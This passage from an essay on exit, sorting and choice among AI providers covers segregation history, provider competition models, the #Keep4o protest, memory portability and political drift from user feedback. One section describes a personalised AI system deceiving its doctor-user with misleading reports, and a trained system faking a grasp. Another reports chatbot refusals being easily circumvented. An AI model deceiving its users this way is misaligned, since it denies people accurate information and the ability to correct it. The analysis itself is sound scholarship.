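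Courts struck down the closures in January 1959, but that year Prince Edward County stopped funding public schools. Most white children went to a new private academy, for a time with the help of public grants. Most of the county's roughly 1,700 Black children had little or no formal schooling until 1963. The Supreme Court ruled against the county in 1964, and the public schools reopened that autumn.

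James Buchanan was teaching at the University of Virginia at the time. In early 1959 he and his colleague Warren Nutter circulated a report arguing that the state should pay for every child's education but need not run the schools. Under their proposal, parents could take the money to private schools. Buchanan and Nutter wrote that they opposed both compulsory segregation and compulsory integration.

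In *Democracy in Chains* (2017), the historian Nancy MacLean argues that the report aided the resistance to *Brown*, and that this resistance shaped Buchanan's wider project of restraining democratic majorities. Phillip Magness, Art Carden and Vincent Geloso replied in 2019 that she had misread the evidence, and noted that Buchanan brought William Hutt, an economist who had attacked apartheid in South Africa, to Virginia as a visitor. Henry Farrell and Steven Teles, who do not share Buchanan's politics, also accused MacLean of turning his career into a conspiracy. Other historians find her account of Virginia more persuasive than her critics do, and think Buchanan and Nutter must have known who would welcome their proposal.

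Buchanan and Nutter proposed a right of exit in Virginia, where many white parents wanted one to preserve segregation, though the surviving evidence does not show that Buchanan shared that aim. A school grant protects a child only if a good school will admit that child, and few private schools in Virginia at the time would have admitted a Black child. In a 1984 letter, Buchanan worried that unregulated school vouchers could lead to segregation by race, class and culture.

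### When living apart helps

Separation did harm in Virginia because it let a powerful majority escape a duty to a minority. It can help a minority that chooses it. In 1999 Canada divided its Northwest Territories to create Nunavut, where about 85 per cent of the people are Inuit. The Inuit had been a minority in the old territory and could now win elections. In Arkansas, the new Jacksonville school district was poorer and had a larger share of Black pupils than the district it left, and a majority of the county's voters had approved the split.

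Some services exist only if the people who need them come together. If a city's 40 deaf children attend 40 different schools, none is likely to teach a class in sign language. A single school for all 40 could, and it could also try new ways of teaching that other cities might copy.

Agreement can also make people more willing to pay for shared services. Alesina, Baqir and Easterly found in *Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions* that American cities with more ethnic division spent smaller shares of their budgets on schools, roads, sewers and rubbish collection. *Racial Segregation and Public School Expenditure* finds that segregation raises average school spending but also widens the gaps between districts in the same metropolitan area. A defender of sorting would welcome the higher average, but the wider gaps leave poorer districts further behind.

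Evidence on whether sorting reduces violence is mixed. Erica Field and colleagues found that mixed neighbourhoods had more violence during the 2002 riots between Hindus and Muslims in the Indian city of Ahmedabad. Many residents of these neighbourhoods lived in old mill housing and would have lost valuable tenancy rights by moving, so they had stayed beside neighbours they feared. But Kimuli Kasara found that after Kenya's disputed 2007 election, violence was more likely where ethnic groups lived apart, perhaps because they trusted each other less.

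### Would equal money make sorting harmless?

If every family had the same income and wealth, the suburb in the earlier example could not take more than its share of the tax base, and zoning would not keep out the poor. States could remove part of the problem without making everyone equally rich. New America's *Redrawing the Lines* (2025) uses computer simulations to find school boundaries that would even out districts' property wealth and reduce segregation. Its three methods are drawing districts from scratch, using county boundaries and merging selected districts (Cleveland and Almes 2026, in *NEPC Review*). Larger districts would be harder to leave, and residents would have to settle more of their disagreements by voting.

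Schelling's 70 people, however, separated even though they all had the same means. Americans also live apart by party, and money only partly explains why. In 2021 Jacob Brown and Ryan Enos measured the political mix around the homes of more than 180 million registered voters, giving each voter's closest neighbours the most weight. They found that a large share of voters had almost no contact with the other party where they lived, and that Democrats and Republicans lived apart even within the same city or neighbourhood.

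Few of the people who are sorted may have moved for political reasons. Jonathan Mummolo and Clayton Nall found in 2017 that Democrats and Republicans often say they would like to live among their own side, but that price, safety and schools matter more when they choose a home. A later study by Brown and several colleagues followed voters from 2008 to 2020 and found that partisan separation had grown. The main cause in Democratic areas was generational change, and in Republican areas it was existing residents becoming more alike in their politics, so limits on moving would have done little to stop the separation.

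Living among like-minded people can change what a person thinks. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of residents from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Each group drew its members from a single city and discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Afterwards, members agreed more with one another, and the liberals had become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Such shifts would have made it easier for each city to decide its own affairs unanimously, but harder for the two to agree on a climate treaty that bound them both.

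## Does choosing among AI systems protect users as exit does?

Neighbours who disagree about politics have to share a town government, but they can use different AI systems. One might want a chatbot that answers every question bluntly, and another might want one that is careful around children. If each uses a system that suits them, they don't have to agree on what values an AI system should have. Swaminathan and Danks (2024) call this approach "AI pluralism" in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*. The alternative is to combine everyone's values in a single system, which would need a rule for settling disagreements.

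Giving each person their own town would be far too expensive. But a company or other body that trains an AI system can adapt it to each of millions of users and still spread the cost of training among them.

### Adjusting, switching and running your own

Users can most easily get a more suitable system by adjusting the one they already use, either by telling it how to behave or by choosing another of the provider's models. This is like internal exit with the government's permission, because the provider decides what users can adjust and can remove any option. The provider also keeps the customer, so it is under little pressure to improve.

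Switching to another AI provider puts pressure on the old one, which loses a customer. But a provider, like a town, can still impose losses on users up to the point where they would be better off leaving.

Some providers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so people can download the model and run it on their own computers. The provider cannot then change or withdraw that copy, which gives the user something close to a veto over later changes. But the provider has already decided how to train the model, and the user still depends on somebody else for a newer one.

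### Rivals with opposite biases

Competition might protect users even if no provider shares their values. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who can choose among AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs.

Suppose there are two companies. Let u be the value of a doctor's decisions to the doctor, and b the extra benefit they bring the first company at the second's expense. The first company values the decisions at u + b and the second at u − b, so the average is u. Suppose the doctor uses the first company's system, and its slanted advice leads to u = 70 and b = 15. The first company gets 85 and the second gets 55. With the best possible advice, u would be 80 and b would be 0, so each company would get 80. The first company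 has no reason to offer that advice, since it already gets 85. The second would gain 25 by offering it, and the doctor would switch to the second company's system.

Suppose the best advice raises u by g and changes b by d. Offering it then brings the first company g + d and the second g − d. These add up to 2g, so at least one company gains when g is positive. An outcome that gives the doctor less than the best is therefore not an equilibrium, because that company could do better by changing its system.

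With k providers, let U₁ to Uₖ be the values they place on the user's decisions. Collina and colleagues require some weighted average of these, adjusted by a constant c, to stay within ε of the user's own valuation:

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε.

A user who picks the best single system then gets, in any equilibrium, at least

U* − 2ε,

where U* is what a provider that fully shared the user's values could deliver. The error counts twice because the average may be wrong by ε about the best outcome and by another ε about the present one. Extra providers can only make the condition easier to meet, since a provider that doesn't help can have a weight of zero.

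The argument depends on providers caring what users do even when they choose a rival, as drug companies do. It also depends on the providers' biases differing. If one drug company sponsored both systems, both providers would prefer the slanted advice, worth 85 to them, and the doctor would remain at 70.

Collina and colleagues tested how well different biases cancel. They had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios in the role of the user, and the same model played the providers by following 100 reworded versions of its instructions. The best weighted combination of providers had about half the squared error of the closest single provider. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was more than 70 per cent. But the errors of providers created by rewording one instruction are probably more random than those of companies, which may share commercial motives. A more realistic test used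 nine language models' answers to American opinion polls. Combinations of models came closer to individual people's answers than the best single model did.

### When users want different things

A provider usually serves many people who disagree. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares two games in which users choose whichever provider serves them best. A provider can vary its system's behaviour from user to user in the personalised game, but must offer everyone the same system in the anonymous game.

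A simplified version of the main example shows why personalisation can help. Ann and Ben each choose among ten investment funds, only one of which is good. Finding it is worth 100 to either, staying out is worth 20, and a blind guess is worth 10 on average. Two providers know which fund is good. The first gets 1 if Ann finds it and 2 if Ben stays out. The second gets 1 if Ben finds it and 2 if Ann stays out.

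In the anonymous game, a provider that names the fund tells both Ann and Ben and gets 1. If both providers keep quiet, Ann and Ben stay out and each provider gets 2, so neither has a reason to speak. In the personalised game, the first provider can tell Ann alone and get 3. That leaves the second with nothing, so it tells Ben and gets 1. Ann and Ben now have 100 each, and competition has cut the first provider's payoff to 1.

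Collina and colleagues call the condition behind this result Weak Market Alignment. It has two parts:

1. What each provider cares about splits into a separate part for each user.
2. Each user's own interests are close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern them.

Ann's interests meet the condition because they combine the first provider's wish that she find the fund with the second's wish that she stay out. When the condition holds, every user in the personalised game does nearly as well as they would with a provider that shared their values and had all the providers' knowledge.

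Strong Market Alignment requires each provider's aims to be close to a weighted sum of the users' interests, with no negative weights. The providers in the example don't meet this condition, since each wants one of the users to miss a good investment. When the condition holds and providers can reveal everything they know, users do well even in the anonymous game. But adding one user whom a provider would rather keep uninformed can undo this result for everyone. In the personalised game, the original users are still guaranteed to do well.

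Personalisation had the opposite effect in the town that charged its movers 3 and its stuck residents 13. The results differ because Collina and colleagues assume that all users can switch. If Ann could not switch, a provider could compete for Ben with good advice while giving Ann whatever advice served the provider's interests. Downloaded models don't allow this, since everyone gets the same copy. Collina and colleagues therefore class them as anonymous, so people who download a model have the weaker guarantee, even though they are the users a provider can least control afterwards.

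Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on opinion polls from 2017 and 2021, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted combinations of models matched each group's answers better than any single model did, and adding models improved the match, though some groups were consistently harder to match. Errors were 30 to 40 per cent larger for the strong condition than for the other.

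The anonymous guarantee also multiplies its error by a factor that grows when no provider gives much weight to a particular user. With one provider, this factor for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best model and over 10,000 with the worst. At a factor of 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced the factor. However, the models were not competing for users, and the researchers defined the models' aims so that the first part of the weak condition held automatically. They also measured average errors, whereas the theorems depend on the worst ones.

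### Do people shop around?

Both papers assume that users can tell which system serves them best and switch to it without expense or effort. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) offers some support for this. In its late 2025 survey of active AI chatbot users, the 170 respondents who gave complete answers about the systems they used had used an average of 2.83 in the past six months, and more than four-fifths had used at least two.

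Awan and colleagues also asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if its price rose by 25 per cent. About 20 per cent said they would switch to a competitor, and another 15 per cent said they would stop using AI tools. If both groups left, OpenAI would lose at least 18 per cent of its revenue from the people surveyed, even if everyone else paid the full increase. Because everyone pays the same price, users who are ready to leave would also protect those who aren't.

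These people are probably unusually willing to switch. Awan and colleagues recruited them mainly through technology forums and professional networks, and about 80 per cent used AI every day. Their answers about a hypothetical price rise are also weaker evidence than actual behaviour. People who use several systems can easily open another account, but may still find it hard to give one up. Some people interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) checked important facts by asking several systems, but one man stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already had on record that he was "crazy about birds".

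It is less clear that users can judge which system is best. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who started with another tool rated it 2.82. Habit may explain part of this gap, but the two groups may also have different tastes.

Few people in the survey seem to have run a model themselves. Llama, Meta's downloadable model, got the lowest rating, 2.95, but only 21 people rated it, and most Llama users used it through another company's service.

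### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 of the posts, from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks.

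Lai argues that these users had only voice, in Hirschman's terms, because they could not exit. Some had built their work around ChatGPT. Others believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Users could open an account with another provider in minutes, but no other provider offered GPT-4o, and OpenAI had not released it for download.

Among the #Keep4o posts Lai studied, 28 per cent of those that mentioned a loss of choice demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Lai found few stories of people moving to other systems, but people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to post under #Keep4o.

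The protest won users only about six more months of GPT-4o. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Users could therefore choose a model inside ChatGPT only as long as OpenAI allowed it.

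OpenAI regarded GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance, a reason that a user veto would have overridden. A user who finds great comfort in a chatbot may be badly placed to judge whether the attachment is harmful, and may be the least willing to leave.

### Taking your memories with you

Many chatbots store what they learn about a user, so leaving gets harder the longer someone stays. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that a company that can keep and search the shared history gains power over a user who has forgotten most of it. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how many people stay for this reason.

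Suppose a user would need ten hours, which she values at $20 each, to give a new chatbot the information her present one has stored. Even if the new one is just as good, her provider can impose losses of up to $200 on her before she would switch. A tool that reduced the work to one hour would lower that limit to $20. A provider can also treat new customers better than old ones, as a town does when it gives newcomers a discount.

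Providers now compete to make it easier for users to switch to them. After the QuitChatGPT campaign led many people to change chatbots, Anthropic offered a tool for bringing memories to its chatbot, Claude, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT*. Google launched its own tool for Gemini in March 2026. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), by the end of October most major chatbots let people download their conversations, and Google and Meta could import chat files from other services, while Claude accepted a summary of the user's memories. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) calls that switch simple for people who know where to look.

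Memories imported into a new chatbot may differ from what the user told the old one. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that an imported summary records one system's interpretation of what a person meant. The new system may also interpret that summary differently. In an experiment in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), a Qwen model answered 47 per cent of questions correctly from its own notes, but only 34 per cent from a Llama model's notes. The Llama model did better with Qwen's notes than with its own. When both models stored memories in the same fixed format, swapping the memories made almost no difference. A common format would therefore make leaving easier, but *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't share one.

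Businesses that pay per request face a different switching cost. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), sending a long history to a new provider cost about 26 times as much as continuing with the old one, which had already processed and saved the history. This ratio is weak evidence of lock-in, because the new provider charged 44 per cent less than the old one would have for processing the history afresh.

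People could avoid much of the problem by keeping their own records and running a model at home. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) predicts that this will become more practical, but acknowledges that collecting the data and paying to process it may currently be too much trouble for most users.

### A system that manages its user

Even a user who can leave without difficulty needs a reason to, and a personalised system may hide it. Swaminathan and Danks describe a doctor who likes performing interesting surgery and therefore tends to judge patients sicker than they are. Her AI system adapts to her by learning from whether the final diagnosis is accurate. If a patient's true need for surgery is 5 out of 10 and the doctor usually adds 2, the system does best by reporting a misleading 3, so that she arrives at 5.

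If the doctor notices that she is operating less than she would like, she may start adding 4, and the system will learn to report 1. Swaminathan and Danks warn that if this loop continues, she may discover the deception and ignore the system. Training the system to learn her real goals would reduce the problem, but they doubt that it could learn them exactly.

They support this with a mathematical argument and with cases of AI systems deceiving people in other settings. One system, which researchers were training to grasp a ball, learned to hold its hand in front of the ball so that it only looked as if it were grasping it. These cases show that training can reward deception, but they don't show how often personalised assistants deceive their users.

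Swaminathan and Danks don't think such deception is always wrong. They would allow it if, among other conditions, the doctor's aims harm someone who would reasonably consent to the deception, and the system misleads the doctor no more than necessary. A patient facing needless surgery might well consent. But the doctor hasn't consented, and she can't leave the system over a deception she doesn't know about. She might discover it by putting the same case to a rival system that reports 5. If she then switched, she would escape the deception, but her patients would have more unnecessary operations.

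## What does choice among AI systems leave undecided?

A woman looking for work can choose which AI system helps her write an application, but the employer chooses the one that screens it. Choosing well protects her from a bad adviser, but not from the systems that employers, officials, legal opponents or criminals use, because she is not the customer and cannot switch to another system.

### Systems that other people choose

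In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose software helps employers screen job applicants. He said more than 100 employers using the software had turned him down, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

An applicant who distrusts one employer's software can apply to another employer, but that may not help if both use the same system. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) notes that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant half the time. The chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 1,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but 1 in 2 if they use one system that gives them all the same result.

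The AI systems that officials use are even harder to avoid. Tech Policy Press' *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy interpretations* describes a test in which several commercial models classified bills under identical instructions. Grok put more than 70 per cent of its weight on a single policy area per bill, while other models spread the weight more widely. An official who relied on Grok might treat a bill as only about housing and miss its effect on disabled tenants. The tenants could complain or vote, but they could not choose a different model for the official to use.

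AI systems can also harm people who have no dealings with whoever is using them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. Patients at those organisations would have been no safer if they had used a different chatbot. Competition among providers may even make such crimes easier, because criminals can also choose among providers and need only one careless enough to help.

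Choice among AI systems also changes what the public knows, though more slowly. People who use different systems still vote in the same elections, so each is affected by what the others come to believe.

### Can users pull AI systems apart?

Providers can train later versions of a system on user feedback. If Democrats and Republicans prefer different systems, each system may learn from a one-sided audience and move towards that audience's views, which may then attract more people who share them. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

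They cite an earlier experiment by several members of the same team, in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid for accuracy. Of all participants, 71 per cent returned to a model they had preferred before. The reported estimates imply that about 77 per cent did so when they could see the brand names and 65 per cent when they could not, so part of this loyalty was to the brand.

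Similar sorting happens outside the laboratory. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1.67 million fact-checking requests to AI systems on the social network X. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), people could choose a fact-checking bot, and 88.8 per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

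Törnberg and colleagues tested whether one-sided feedback changes a model, using two identical copies and 500 survey questions that divide the parties. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and fifty simulated users each picked a best and a worst answer according to how popular the answers were in their party. One copy learned from an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The researchers chose this extreme split as a stress test.

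The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply. The two copies of a small Qwen model gave different answers to 41 per cent of the questions, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 per cent for a Mistral model. In all five runs with each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. The Qwen copies also differed on subjects that the researchers had left out of the training, such as foreign policy. The copies of the other two models did so less consistently.

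The size of the effect depends heavily on the training. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3 to 4 per cent of questions for Qwen and Mistral. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because the researchers did not train two copies on the same feedback for comparison. Real audiences of AI systems are also probably much less one-sided. If two systems competed for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a gap of 19.9 points would give each system an audience split of about 60–40, while a 90–10 split would require a gap of 80 points.

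Providers could also prevent much of the divergence by pooling feedback. Two copies of a smaller Qwen model differed on 31.9 per cent of questions when each learned only from its own audience. The share fell to 16.9 per cent when half of the simulated users came from the general population, and to 3.8 per cent when all of them did. The researchers ran each test only once.

To see what might happen over time, they simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. Each model has a political position z between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and its audience has an average view f. After each round the model moves to

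z + η(f − z) − λz,

where η is how strongly it responds to its audience and λ is how strongly the provider pulls it back to neutral. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, a neutral model whose audience averages 0.32 moves to 0.016 after one round. If its audience never changed, it would settle at about 0.27. With a stronger pull of λ = 0.05, it would settle at 0.16.

In the simulation, the audiences changed because users preferred models closer to their own views. Small initial differences between the four models grew, and the models mostly kept their original order from left to right. When all four learned from the same pooled feedback, they stayed close together. But the main simulation assumed that users care about politics at near the highest level the earlier experiment could justify. Under other plausible assumptions, the differences did not grow. No one has shown that real users would notice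 the differences this kind of training produces and switch because of them.

If the spiral occurs, users' choices will change what other users can choose from. Someone who picked a system for its help with programming might find it drifting towards the politics of its other users. Tiebout's families did not have this problem, because each town's taxes and services were more or less set.

### One system that answers each side differently

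A provider could keep Democrats and Republicans on one system by having it adapt to each user. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that identified each user's party. The Mistral model then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 to 4 per cent.

Commercial models already change their answers when people state their politics. In every model analysed in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), ideology changed answers more than any other personal detail did. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that tests for political bias partly measure how models adapt to the person who seems to be asking.

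The effect seems much smaller when ChatGPT relies on what it remembers about a user. Just before the American elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton had 160 people ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory on and off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. These results are preliminary, and individual answers can change much more than the average. One Michigan Democrat got an answer rated neutral with memory off and one rated as far towards the Democrats as the scale allowed with memory on.

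Users can turn memory off, but many may like the answers they get with it on. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research suggesting that people prefer personalised chatbots that share their political views, even though these leave them less informed. Users who enjoy such answers have little reason to leave, and some of the harm falls on other voters.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* uses a theoretical model to explain why users learn less from a system biased toward pleasing them, even if they know about the bias. Suppose crime is equally likely to have risen or fallen, and Carl would like to hear that it rose. His system says it rose whenever it did, and also half the time when it fell. If Carl knows this, the answer "crime rose" should make him only two-thirds confident that it did. If he takes the answer at face value, he will be certain. Suppose Dana's system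 has the opposite bias and she trusts it completely. She and Carl will be certain of opposite things half the time, although both systems have the correct information.

### What should users be unable to change?

Leading providers already let users change some of their models' behavior but not all of it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, lets users change defaults such as tone. But neither users nor the businesses that build products on the models can override its highest rules, which include a ban on helping to create biological or nuclear weapons. Similarly, under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, users can ask for crude language or brutally honest criticism, but Claude must not help with weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever its instructions.

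Limits on political answers are less firm. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Through the interface for software developers, Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 per cent. The companies' consumer apps refused to choose, though the lead researcher later got them to answer with simple prompts. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is objective by default and that the developer interface does not reflect what its users experience. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an earlier test in which Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes, while the limits on other chatbots were easy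 to get around.

In 2023 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed "personalisation within bounds". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) summarises this as letting people adapt models as they like unless doing so breaks certain community values or rules. Sorensen and colleagues similarly want "steerable" models, which faithfully reflect a perspective the user chooses, such as a school of philosophy or a particular culture's values. They would forbid some perspectives, such as hate speech, but admit that any list of permitted ones may be subjective or arbitrary.

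Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, try to make the limits less arbitrary by basing them on something other than people's preferences. Their fixed floor requires a system to solve users' problems competently while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, a system can adapt to each user's language and customs, and to values on which reasonable people differ, such as how much adult children owe their parents. It could write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial or help someone bribe an official, even where most people accept bribery. Refusing to help with bribery would protect non-users, since a bribe that gets one family a hospital bed may leave another without one.

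Kazeev and Phan deny that their floor is just a set of Western values. They argue that people can check accuracy against reality and honesty against what the system itself represents as true, whereas only a survey can establish what a society thinks about gender roles. The argument works well for facts but less well for lawfulness, because they define the rule of law as the predictable application of rules, which need not mean obeying every statute. Someone must still decide which statutes a system may disregard. They also concede that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so the floor has to allow some spin. Users' freedom to switch therefore creates an incentive to loosen the standard of honesty that Kazeev and Phan want to protect.

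Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that everyone shares a deep set of goals that AI could serve. They think societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, and they worry that aligning AI to one set of values may impose one group's values on others. They propose that AI systems follow the norms of each setting, so that an assistant for comedy writers could make jokes that would be wrong in customer service. This approach suits a system that serves one community, but it helps less when an employer and a job applicant disagree about what a screening system may consider, because they need a common rule.

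On political questions, the Manhattan Institute favours AI systems that are accurate and neutral between lawful views, because it fears that systems with different politics would increase polarisation. The political scientist Andrew Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that people might feel less coerced if they could choose among such systems, but he also worried about echo chambers. If every system were neutral, people would have a shared source, but those who wanted a system with particular politics could not choose one.

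### Who sets the limits, and can anyone leave them?

Companies now write most of these limits, and governments influence them through law and as customers. A 2025 US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers had not deliberately built in partisan judgments, unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them.

Asking the public would not produce a unanimous answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wanted from AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49 per cent mentioned it, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. People also disagreed about whether AI should have guardrails. The survey asked for only a few sentences, so many people who left out truthfulness probably still want it.

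Pooling everyone's feedback does not avoid the problem, because the provider still has to combine conflicting preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealised conditions, a standard training method works like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to another picked at random.

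Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer a direct answer and 49 per cent prefer the same answer with a warning. If the provider scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative, the direct answer wins. Suppose the provider then adds a version with a clumsier warning, which everyone ranks just below the version with the original warning. The direct answer still scores 51 per cent, but the version with the original warning now scores 74.5 per cent, the average of 49 per cent against the direct answer and 100 per cent against the clumsier version. It now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. If the provider instead recorded only which answer won each two-way vote, the direct answer would still win. The choice of scoring method, which few users know about, can therefore decide the result, and neither method gives anyone a veto.

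Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling within one company may not be enough if rival companies attract different parties. They suggest that companies could share reference data and evaluation standards, perhaps with government help. But as providers become more alike, users can gain less by switching.

Suppose a user values her current assistant at $100 a month, its best rival at $95 and a downloaded model she runs herself at $60. If only her provider adopts a rule that makes its assistant worth $30 less to her, she can switch and lose just $5. If every provider adopts the rule, she loses $30. The downloaded model limits her loss from shared rules to $40, as long as it doesn't follow them too.

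A criminal could download a model that lacks a limit meant to protect other people, so such a limit works only if hardly anyone can escape it. There is a strong case for a rule against helping with biological weapons that no user can escape, because the possible harm is so great. The case is much weaker for a rule about how to discuss immigration, because one person's escape from it does little harm to others and people disagree deeply about what the rule should be.
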